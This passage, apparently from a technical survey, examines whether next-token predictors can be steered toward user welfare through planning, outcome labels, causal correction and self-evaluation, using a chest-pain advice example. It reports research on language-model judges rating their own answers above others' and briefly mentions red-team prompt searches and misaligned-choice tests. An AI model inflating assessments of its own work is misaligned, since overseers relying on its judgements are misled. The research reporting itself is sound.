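In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) generated new mazes throughout training to rule out memorisation of examples as the cause of failure. The standard set-up still failed, even on mazes of nine nodes. Hiding or randomly replacing some of the true path made the task learnable, because the model then had to practise tracing parts of an arm. Frydenlund calls the case against next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", but these remedies worked less well as the mazes grew.

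Thankaraj and colleagues kept ordinary teacher forcing but changed the training text, inserting a later node from the path before the path itself. Models trained this way could generate their own subgoal and then solve mazes with longer arms. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer, as current reasoning models do, may help for the same reason. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves cite work in which models learn otherwise unlearnable tasks once the training text spells out the steps first.

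The failure is real, but it depends heavily on how the training text presents the problem. The maze also lacks the clues that normally help a reader anticipate how a text will end, since its nodes have no meaning and its connections come in random order. A reply to a worried patient contains many such clues, but it may still resemble the maze if a few tokens settle the choice between A and B and the rest is then easy to predict. The objection concerns learning from true prefixes, while the combined objective scores answers that the model has written itself. Training on the combined objective still starts from whatever the earlier training taught.

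### Signs of planning in trained models

Researchers have also looked for plans inside existing models. Rhyming verse is useful for this because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line was close to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the output changed, so that representation was influencing what the model wrote.

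Such experiments can support claims of different strength. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between a position in the network from which a researcher can decode the coming rhyme and one that drives it. A position drives the rhyme only if replacing its activity with activity from a run aimed at another rhyme redirects the output toward that other rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two parts. Forward planning forms a representation of the goal word that helps to bring that word about, and backward planning uses the representation to choose the words that lead up to it. A writer who decides to end a line with "rabbit" but doesn't choose the earlier words to lead up to it has done only forward planning.

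*What's the plan?* reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports weaker evidence that a planned word shapes the words before it. In the larger Qwen-3 models, those with 8 billion to 14 billion weights, steering the internal features for a rhyme changed the final word, but the words leading up to it did not reliably fit the new rhyme better.

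Trained models therefore look ahead to some extent, at least over a line of verse. This counts against the strong claim that next-token predictors only improvise. It does not show that the next-token loss alone produced the ability, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training. Choosing a rhyme eight words ahead also requires much less planning than arranging a page of advice around its conclusion.

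Some developers try to train lookahead directly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called latent lookahead. At chosen points, the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times before it writes the next token. Training pushes each hidden step to predict one of the true upcoming tokens, and later steps can revise earlier ones. In a Sudoku, for instance, the first empty cell may seem to allow either 1 or 3. If the model looks ahead to a cell that can only be 3, it can work out that the first cell is 1.

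A two-layer model trained from scratch with this method solved 35.5% of full-size Sudokus, compared with 12.5% with ordinary next-token training. On small Sudokus it reached 93.5%, compared with 78% for the same network without lookahead and 80% for a 32-layer network, so extra depth does not explain the gain. On mazes it improved results only from 18.5% to 21.5%. When Noci and colleagues added the method to two existing language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about level with ordinary training. The models seemed to have trouble learning to use lookahead after pre-training.

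### Where the lookahead ends

All of these methods look ahead over text. The hidden steps in latent lookahead learn to predict later tokens of the training text, and the plan for a couplet is a plan for its last word. The recursion that defines the soft value starts at the token that ends the answer. Nothing follows that token, so its score is its reward $r$, with no $V$ to add. Whether the user with chest tightness then sees a doctor affects the calculation only if $R$ already reflects it. Extending the text to cover the user's later messages would add only what the user chooses to write, which may be "thanks" whether or not they see a doctor.

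The two worlds with identical text show that the result depends on $R$. Both have the same reference model and formula, but the second reverses the welfare scores of A and B. With the second world's correct scores and $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives A a probability of 0.93, and expected welfare is +0.89. If a developer in that world used the first world's scores, the model would again produce B 69% of the time, and expected welfare would be −0.43. The predictor would plan equally well with either set of scores, so the correct scores have to come from another source.

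## Asking a predictor for text that led to good outcomes

The scores could come from the training text itself. A developer can label each text with how things turned out, train a model on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss, and then begin every answer with the label for a good outcome. The model is still only a predictor, but the label makes it predict what people write in cases that end well.

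### How a label changes the prediction

Write $g$ for the label "good". If a model has matched its training text perfectly, then after a question $x$ and the good label it gives the answer $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x,g)=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(g\mid x,y)}{p(g\mid x)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the answer's ordinary probability by the share of such answers that carry the label, and the denominator makes the results sum to one.

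In the chest-tightness case, suppose a labeller marks every text with answer B (exercises and a medical check) as good and every other text as bad. Given the good label, the ideal model always answers B, and expected welfare is +1. A less strict labeller might mark B good every time, the refusal C 36.8% of the time and A (exercises only) 13.5% of the time. The model would then give A a probability of 0.26, B 0.69 and C 0.05. These probabilities match the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ because the labelling rates are proportional to $e^{R}$. In principle, prediction with labels can therefore produce the same policy as the combined objective without reinforcement learning.

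### Game scores, ratings and classifiers

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. The researchers took records of earlier play and added a number called the return-to-go before each action. This number is the sum of all rewards from that point to the end. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the return-to-go, the current state and the preceding steps. To use the model, they set the first return-to-go to the score they wanted, and after each action they subtracted the reward the model had earned.

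In the simplest example, an agent on a small network of points receives a penalty of one for each step until it reaches a goal. The training data consisted only of random walks. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return, the model produced the shortest paths, although nobody had demonstrated how to find them.

On harder tasks, Chen and colleagues compared their model with Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the future value of each action. On Atari games, scored so that 100 matches a professional gamer, their model reached 267.5 on Breakout, against 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning, but only 15.4 on Qbert, against 104.2. On simulated running and hopping tasks, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the data. Imitating only the best-scoring part of the data often did about as well as training with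 the labels, so the labels may have helped largely by picking out the better data.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, used a similar method to fine-tune language models. They joined each pair of answers that people had compared into a single text, with a phrase such as "a bad answer is" before the worse one and "a good answer is" before the better one. The loss covered the answers but not the feedback phrases. Because the two answers were often similar, a model could lower its loss by copying the first, so the researchers randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. At run time, they prompted the model with the positive phrase alone.

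Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare the outputs. For summaries, the raters preferred the new method 45.3% of the time and reinforcement learning from human feedback 30.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%. On small models, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Despite the word "hindsight" in the method's name, the ratings in the training data measured approval, because they came from people who had read the answers but had not seen what the answers led to.

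Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added the labels during pre-training, a method called conditional pretraining. They trained a model with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. They graded each sentence or line of code with an automatic scorer and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it in the training text. In one of three tasks, the scorer was a toxic-comment classifier. Samples from an ordinarily trained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for samples from the conditionally trained model that began with the good marker.

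Dropping low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but on the other two tasks, which concerned personal information and Python style, it reduced general capability more than any other method Korbak and colleagues tried. Conditional pretraining lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it later. The labelled model matched an ordinarily pretrained model on language benchmarks but was worse at writing working code. Labels also worked better when present from the start. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the labelled model scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that saw labels only in the second half of training. When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, they were still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

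### Labels and curated text since 2025

Developers still filter pre-training text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the model's pre-training text, with separate safety training afterwards. Other recent work keeps more of the text and labels it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address of each document's source before its text. Prompting with the address of the English Wikipedia made the model's output less toxic. That address identifies a site where editors remove abuse, although it is not a rating of toxicity.

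*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of their length. While the trained model writes, a search procedure steers away from continuations in which the tag is likely to appear.

A label can also make a model harder to divert. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that whoever writes the context can change an ordinary predictor's guess about the text's source. In the earlier example, a user who writes like a regular on a joke forum might make the casual adviser more likely. With a "careful" label, the model would predict the careful adviser whatever the user's tone. Castillo and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 844 kinds of label, supplied through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. The model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable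 models. Their labels describe features of the upcoming text, such as its subject, rather than its effects on readers.

Developers can also write new text that contains the judgement they want, such as the descriptions of well-behaved AI systems mentioned earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%, while adding synthetic documents of this kind, which made up roughly 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. Adding the documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the rates were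 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with added documents. Average scores across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points. These results are weak evidence about how users would fare, because they come from multiple-choice questions about what an AI system should do, written by another language model.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that even a perfectly safe corpus would not be enough, because a model can combine harmless material into harmful behaviour. It proposes inserting written reflections on safety into the text at regular intervals. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) departs from the ordinary loss by continuing pre-training with preference optimisation on text the model has written itself. This raises the probability of preferred continuations over rejected ones.

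None of this pre-training work labels texts by what happened to the people who read them. Such labels would be closer to user welfare, but they would also depend partly on chance.

### When the good outcome was luck

Suppose half of the texts give risky financial advice and the other half give safe advice. The risky advice leaves the user 10 points better off in 10% of cases and 5 points worse off in the rest, an average of −3.5. The safe advice always leaves the user 2 points better off. Each text has a label recording the user's actual outcome.

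A developer who wants the best for users asks the model for text that led to +10. Only risky advice led to +10, so the model always gives risky advice, and its users lose 3.5 points on average. More data or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts correctly that text labeled +10 contains risky advice. For every person who gained 10 points from this advice, nine others lost points, but their texts have a different label.

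Asking for +2 would produce the safe advice, but the developer would need to know the best result that can be achieved reliably, which differs from question to question. With decision transformers, however, the first return-to-go is generally set higher than the theoretical maximum, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026).

Sometimes no target outcome will make a predictor reliably choose the best action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two actions that can only succeed or fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but people in the data choose the good action only 10% of the time. Successes from the good action then make up 9% of all cases, and so do successes from the bad action. A model asked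 for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem in the chest case. Suppose answer A leaves 95% of users one point better off and the remaining 5%, who have a heart problem, 39 points worse off. The average change is still −1 point. If a text is labeled good whenever the user ended up better off, the good texts include 95% of those with A, all of those with B, and none of the refusals. Asking for a good outcome would then raise the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.73.

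Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove when asking for an outcome is sound. The main condition is that actions almost determine their results. The data must also contain enough cases that reached the requested return, and the target must fall by the reward earned at each step, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. The gap between the requested return and the average return achieved is then at most

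$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the chance that a step departs from its usual result, $\alpha$ is the minimum share of cases that reached the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the gap disappears, and asking for the best achievable return gives the best policy.

For the financial advice, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $H$ is 1, which gives a bound of 2.2. The theorem guarantees nothing here, because no gap can exceed 1 once the outcomes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

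Long tasks can be difficult even when chance plays no part. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the number of records needed grows with the task's length $H$ as $10^{H/2}$. The method needs whole records that went well, because it generally cannot join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another.

The method's early successes came partly because chance played little role in the tasks. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that Atari games and simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so. A toxicity classifier also gives the same sentence the same score each time. But two people can follow the same advice and fare very differently.

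Paster and colleagues fix this by labelling each case with the average return of cases in which the agent behaved similarly. The risky advice is then labelled −3.5 and the safe advice +2, so asking for the highest label gives the safe advice. For long sequences of actions, the hard part is deciding which cases are similar. Paster and colleagues train one network to sort records into groups and a second to predict how the environment will respond. They penalise the first network when its groups help the second predict, which pushes it to group records by what the agent did rather than by luck.

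They tested the fix on three tasks with random elements, on a scale where 1.0 is the maximum expected return. In a simple gambling task, ordinary outcome labels gave a score of −0.02 and average-return labels gave 1.0. Switching to average-return labels also raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048.

### Predicting an answer and choosing one

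Averages can still mislead if the people in the data knew something that the text leaves out. Suppose the replies to the chest message come from doctors who have already seen each patient's ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the text never mentions the ECG. The doctors reassure the 80% of patients whose ECG is normal and send the other 20% to hospital. Everyone does well, so reassurance and referral have the same excellent average outcome.

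A model trained on these texts and asked for a good outcome will reassure 80% of users without having seen their ECGs. One in five of those users will have an abnormal ECG, so 16% of all users will be falsely reassured. Labelling by the average outcome does not prevent this, because the average for reassurance comes only from patients whom a doctor had reason to reassure.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace such errors to the difference between conditioning on an action and choosing it. Conditioning means learning that a doctor reassured the patient, which is evidence that the ECG was normal. Choosing to reassure a patient without seeing the ECG is no evidence about it at all. They mark a chosen action with the operator "do". In the example,

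$$P(\text{normal}\mid\text{reassure})=1,\qquad P(\text{normal}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{reassure}))=0.8.$$

An ordinary predictor uses the first number even when it has written the reassurance itself. If it happens to write "This is only stress", it continues as a doctor who had seen a normal ECG would, and may tell the user that they don't need a follow-up. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

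The same mistake can run through a whole conversation. Let the user write $x_1$, the model reply with $x_2$ and the user answer with $x_3$, and let $\theta$ stand for the hidden facts that a human writer would have known. The correct belief about those facts is

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2),x_3)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

An ordinary predictor also multiplies by $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, so it treats its own reply as evidence about $\theta$. Asking for a good outcome can cause the same error. The developer chooses the label, but the model treats it as evidence that the outcome was good. In the financial example, it predicts as if the risky investment were certain to pay off.

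Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that imitates an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs when it treated its own past choices as the expert's, but moved to the best machine in all three when it learned only from the payouts that followed its choices. Three runs only illustrate the errors, which follow from the probabilities.

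In the proposed correction, the model writes its own reply during training, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have written at that point. The loss penalises the model for giving the expert's reply a low probability, but the conversation continues from the model's reply. Since the model's replies do not depend on the ECG, the model learns not to treat them as evidence about the ECG.

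This correction makes the model a better imitator, but it does not make the first reply safe. The corrected model would still begin by reassuring 80% of users, because the doctors gave reassurance that often. To choose well, a system needs an estimate of how each reply affects users when it is given without seeing the ECG. Under that condition, reassurance leads to a good outcome for 80% of users, while a recommendation to get checked might do so for nearly all of them.

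The correction also cannot rely on recorded text alone, because a recording shows what the doctor wrote after the doctor's own words, not after the model's. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from such recordings an open problem. They expect the error to be small when the conversation reveals the hidden facts, as when the user pastes in the ECG report. The error is likely to be large when the user's message is brief and ambiguous, like the chest message.

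### Where the labels come from

If developers in the two worlds with identical text labelled every answer with the true expected welfare of giving it, their training texts would differ. When asked for an answer with the highest label, one model would recommend a medical check and the other would offer only breathing exercises. The next-token loss can stay the same only because the labels now supply the evaluation of welfare.

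## Whether the same model can judge its own outputs

The model itself would be the cheapest source of welfare labels. Its training text includes medical textbooks, complaints about bad advice and accounts by people who ignored chest pain. It may therefore be able to mark answer A (exercises only) as poor, even though it writes A 70% of the time.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that models can assess their own answers. They sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question and that answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability the model assigned to "True" as its judgment. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, so the researchers could check each judgment against a known answer.

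The models had between 800 million and 52 billion weights, and nearly all the experiments used models without post-training. The models' verdicts on their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did this better. When the prompt included worked examples, the verdicts were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers with a verdict of 0.8 were right. The verdicts improved further when the model was first shown several of its other samples.

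A developer could instead ask the model "Will this answer leave the user better off?" and read the probability it assigns to "Yes". But there is no answer key for that question, so checking the calibration would require finding out what happened to users. The verdict is also a next-token prediction, so in the two worlds with identical text, the models would give the same verdict on A, and one of them would be wrong.

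The model's verdict on a reply can still differ from how likely it is to write that reply. Someone on a forum might answer the chest message with breathing exercises, yet say "No, get that checked" if a friend showed them the same reply and asked whether it was safe. A model trained on both kinds of text can assign a high probability to A as a reply and to "No" as a verdict on A.

### A reward inside the next-token scores

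In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can get a reward from a model's logits, without prompting the model for a judgment. Logits are the raw numbers that the network computes for each possible next token. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the token probabilities.

The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which takes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour optimal. One such method fits a score $Q(s,a)$ for each token $a$ after the text $s$ by maximising the sum, over the expert's text, of

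$$Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

If the $Q$ values are logits, this expression is the log-probability of token $a$. Maximising it is the same as minimising the next-token loss, so the logits of a fully trained model already solve the problem.

To get from scores to rewards, Li and colleagues run the soft Bellman equation backwards and subtract the soft value of what follows from each token's score:

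$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s\oplus a)=\log p(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s\oplus a).$$

When these rewards are added up over a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$, every value after the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero. What remains is

$$R(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

Since $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to the question, this reward ranks answers only by their log-probability. In the chest case, if we treat each kind of answer as a single outcome, A's reward is higher than B's (exercises and a medical check) by $\log(0.70/0.25)$, or about 1.03. Li and colleagues note that an answer that is frequent in the training text will get a higher reward. So the reward measures what the people who wrote that text tended to write. It would track welfare only if they nearly always wrote what was best for the reader. The derivation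 assumes near-optimal experts, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, but few people would describe those who write on the web that way.

Using this reward as the score in the combined objective makes the problem worse. With $\beta=1$, tilting squares each probability and renormalises, which raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.88 and lowers expected welfare from −0.45 to −0.77. Li and colleagues list this kind of self-reinforcing bias among the limitations of their method.

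On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a method has to pick the better of two answers, the reward was right 70.2% of the time. This was about level with the best of four trained reward models (70.1%) and better than asking the model itself for a verdict (64.6%). On the hardest pairs, the reward was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while asking for a verdict was right 57.8% of the time. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the results do not show how much of the reward came from pre-training.

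In another experiment, reinforcement learning with this reward raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Making likely answers more likely helps when the most likely answer is usually right. That may be true for many mathematics problems, but it isn't true in the chest case.

The reward also depends on the prompt. On preferences from an academic setting, the preferred answer got the higher reward 76.9% of the time with an academic instruction and 30.4% of the time with an instruction written for entertainment. In the chest case, the line about a hospital triage nurse made B more likely than A, so B would now get the higher reward.

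Asking the model for a verdict is a special case of the same formula, in which the context contains the question, the answer A and "Is the answer correct?", and the whole continuation is "Yes". Both methods use log-probabilities, but the reward for A reflects how often people write A, while the verdict reflects how often people say yes when asked about A. The verdict seems better for welfare, because the verdict question can at least mention the user's interests.

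### When judging is easier than writing

A model's verdict on its own answers is useful only if it judges better than it writes. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of the answers the model rates highly minus the average quality of all the answers it sampled.

Suppose the model in the chest case accepts A 30% of the time, B 90% and C (refusal) 10%. The accepted answers are then 48% A, 51% B and 1% C, with an expected welfare of +0.03. The gap is 0.48. A judge that accepted A, B and C at the same rate would have a gap of zero, and one that favoured A would have a negative gap.

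Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pre-training computation, at least when the model explained its reasoning before giving a score.

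On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller models apparently could not check a grid reliably. Current models are far stronger and can presumably check such puzzles, but the trivia result should still hold for any fact that a model has not learned.

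In the chest case, asking the model for a verdict on its own answer can help if it writes A because people tend to answer the question they were asked. A question about risks prompts the model to use facts that a request for breathing exercises does not. Asking for a verdict won't help if nobody has yet written about the danger.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that research that finds judging easier than writing usually compares writing a solution with checking one against a given standard. Producing the standard is also a writing task, and when models have to list every acceptable answer, they leave some out without saying so. User welfare has no ready-made standard, so to judge A, a model must first think of the ways A could go wrong. If it never considers the heart, it won't notice that A leaves it out. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that where no exact check exists,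 selecting outputs with a judge raises their expected quality but cannot guarantee a correct one.

Repeating the process does not solve this problem. When Song and colleagues trained models on the answers they had accepted and then had them judge again, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected answers that were rare but correct. B is the rarer answer in the chest case.

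### Preference for one's own answers

A model may also rate its own answers too highly. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models rated their own samples as more plausible, and in Song and colleagues' experiments, models most often gave themselves 10 out of 10.

Much stronger models still show the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated conversations with patients, the bias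 was about half as large.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that a model that scores its own answers above other models' answers might be biased, or might have written better ones. Ansari and colleagues avoided the common mistake of confusing the two by comparing judgements of the same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the difference.

The cause is less clear. One proposal is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias remained among outputs of similar predictability, and that it depended on whether the judge recognised the output as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of prose. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the judges'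 severity, it found no significant bias, but labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's shifted the scores. However, the bias weakened slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer.

A model might also favour its own answers because it writes and judges by the same standards. If it treats a calm, short reply as good medical communication, it will write such replies and then rank them highly, whether or not it recognises them as its own. The judge would then tend to miss the same dangers as the writer, which would be a serious problem for user welfare. A judge from another developer might catch some of these dangers, but models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same ones.

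### Predicting how people's lives go

All of these tests concern the quality of answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing judgments of welfare. The researchers gave four models facts about 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries, such as their income, health, education and country, and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all well behind current systems.

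The models' predictions were off by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary linear regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to other people in the same survey. The models did worst on the least satisfied people, who may have the most to lose from bad advice. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, actual country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while most predicted averages were within half a point of it.

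The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how closely words are associated in text, where education often stands for success. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers linking life satisfaction to absurd traits, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models then extended the invented finding smoothly to traits with wording between those two.

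Judging an answer is a different task from predicting life satisfaction, because a judge in the chest case only has to rank B above A for this user. An error of 1.6 points is large, given that losing a job shifts life satisfaction by roughly 0.4 points, but an error about how satisfied the user is overall would affect both scores equally. The wrong weights are more worrying because they can change which answer scores higher. If a poor student asks whether to take a paid job or stay in college, a judge that underrates income and overrates education may pick the wrong advice.

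Judging welfare also requires predicting what an answer would change, and the survey only shows which people are satisfied. A model could therefore predict life satisfaction perfectly and still be wrong about an answer's effects.

### What the judge knows about the user

Even a judge with perfect medical knowledge needs information about the user, because the same answer can have positive expected welfare for one user and negative for another. In the version of the chest case where answer A leaves most users one point better off and those with a heart problem 39 points worse off, the average of −1 assumed that 5% of users had a heart problem. The expected welfare of A is +0.6 for a young user with a 1% risk and −7 for an older smoker with a 20% risk.

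Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety rating changes when the rater has information about the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile.

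For highly vulnerable users, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question so the answering model could use them. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about one point below the rating from a judge without the profile.

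No human experts checked o3's ratings, and a list of hardships in the prompt may make any judge more cautious. Kempermann and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The direction makes sense, because advice to put savings into an index fund is worse for someone who needs the money for rent next month. A model that judges its own answer from the user's message alone has no profile of the user's circumstances, so its rating will be too high for the users most at risk.

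### Preferring an outcome and acting on it

A model that judges outcomes well may still not use that judgement when it writes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes that models say they prefer affect the quality of the models' writing.

The researchers first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or some number of another species. From these choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the estimate, so the preferences were consistent.

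The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that, if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in whether this outcome ranked high or low for that model. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the prompts' promises. The researchers made similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

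| Text written with | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a high-ranked outcome | a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| an appeal to make a strong effort | no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| a harmful outcome | no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

A win rate of 50% means the change made no difference, so the preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the writing. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The appeal to effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

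The harmful outcomes did lower quality, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop could be a learned reaction to certain topics rather than evidence that models weigh consequences. The drop also varied by type of document. Grant abstracts for harmful causes won only 29.9% of comparisons, while for incident reports the figure was 46.9%, with an interval that included 50%.

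The study does not show that models ignore what their answers do to users. The promised outcomes, such as saving a panda, were unrelated to the content of the texts, such as a translation, whereas in the chest case the consequences follow from what the answer recommends. Preferences may matter more there. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' stated preferences showed up in their advice on donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The outcomes in the experiment also concerned countries, religions, animals and policies rather than the user, and the researchers did not test the newest frontier models.

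A model's judgement of welfare may not automatically shape its answers. A developer can explicitly ask the model for that judgement, then use it to select or revise answers.

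## Adding evaluation while the weights stay fixed

An evaluator can change a system's answers without changing the weights of the model that writes them. It can affect the text the model reads, the choice among finished answers, the probability of each token, or the activity inside the network. In the chest-tightness case, the unaided model gives answer B (exercises and a medical check) 25% of the time, and expected welfare is −0.45.

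### Instructions, examples and revision

Changing the prompt takes the least extra computation. A developer adds an instruction such as "consider what could go wrong for this user", or a few sample conversations in which the reply recommends a check. The model then predicts the next token of this longer text. The line about a hospital triage nurse made B much more likely in this way, and the model had to process only a few extra tokens.

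The developer evaluates in advance, when choosing the prompt, and nothing checks the model's answer. An instruction also works only through what the model has learned to associate with it. A request for caution may produce cautious wording without a recommendation to see a doctor, and during a long emotional conversation the model can stop acting like the character the prompt set up.

In revision, the model writes a draft, and a critic reads the question and the draft and describes how the advice might affect the user. The model then writes a new answer with the criticism in its context. The critic can be the same model, another model or a person.

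If the critic accepts drafts at the rates used earlier, 30% for A (exercises only), 90% for B and 10% for C (refusal), it rejects 56% of all drafts. If the model rewrites the rejected drafts as B 80% of the time, and as A or C 10% of the time each, the final probability of B is 0.67 and expected welfare is +0.41. If the model instead ignored the criticism and drew a fresh answer for each rejected draft, expected welfare would rise only to −0.24.

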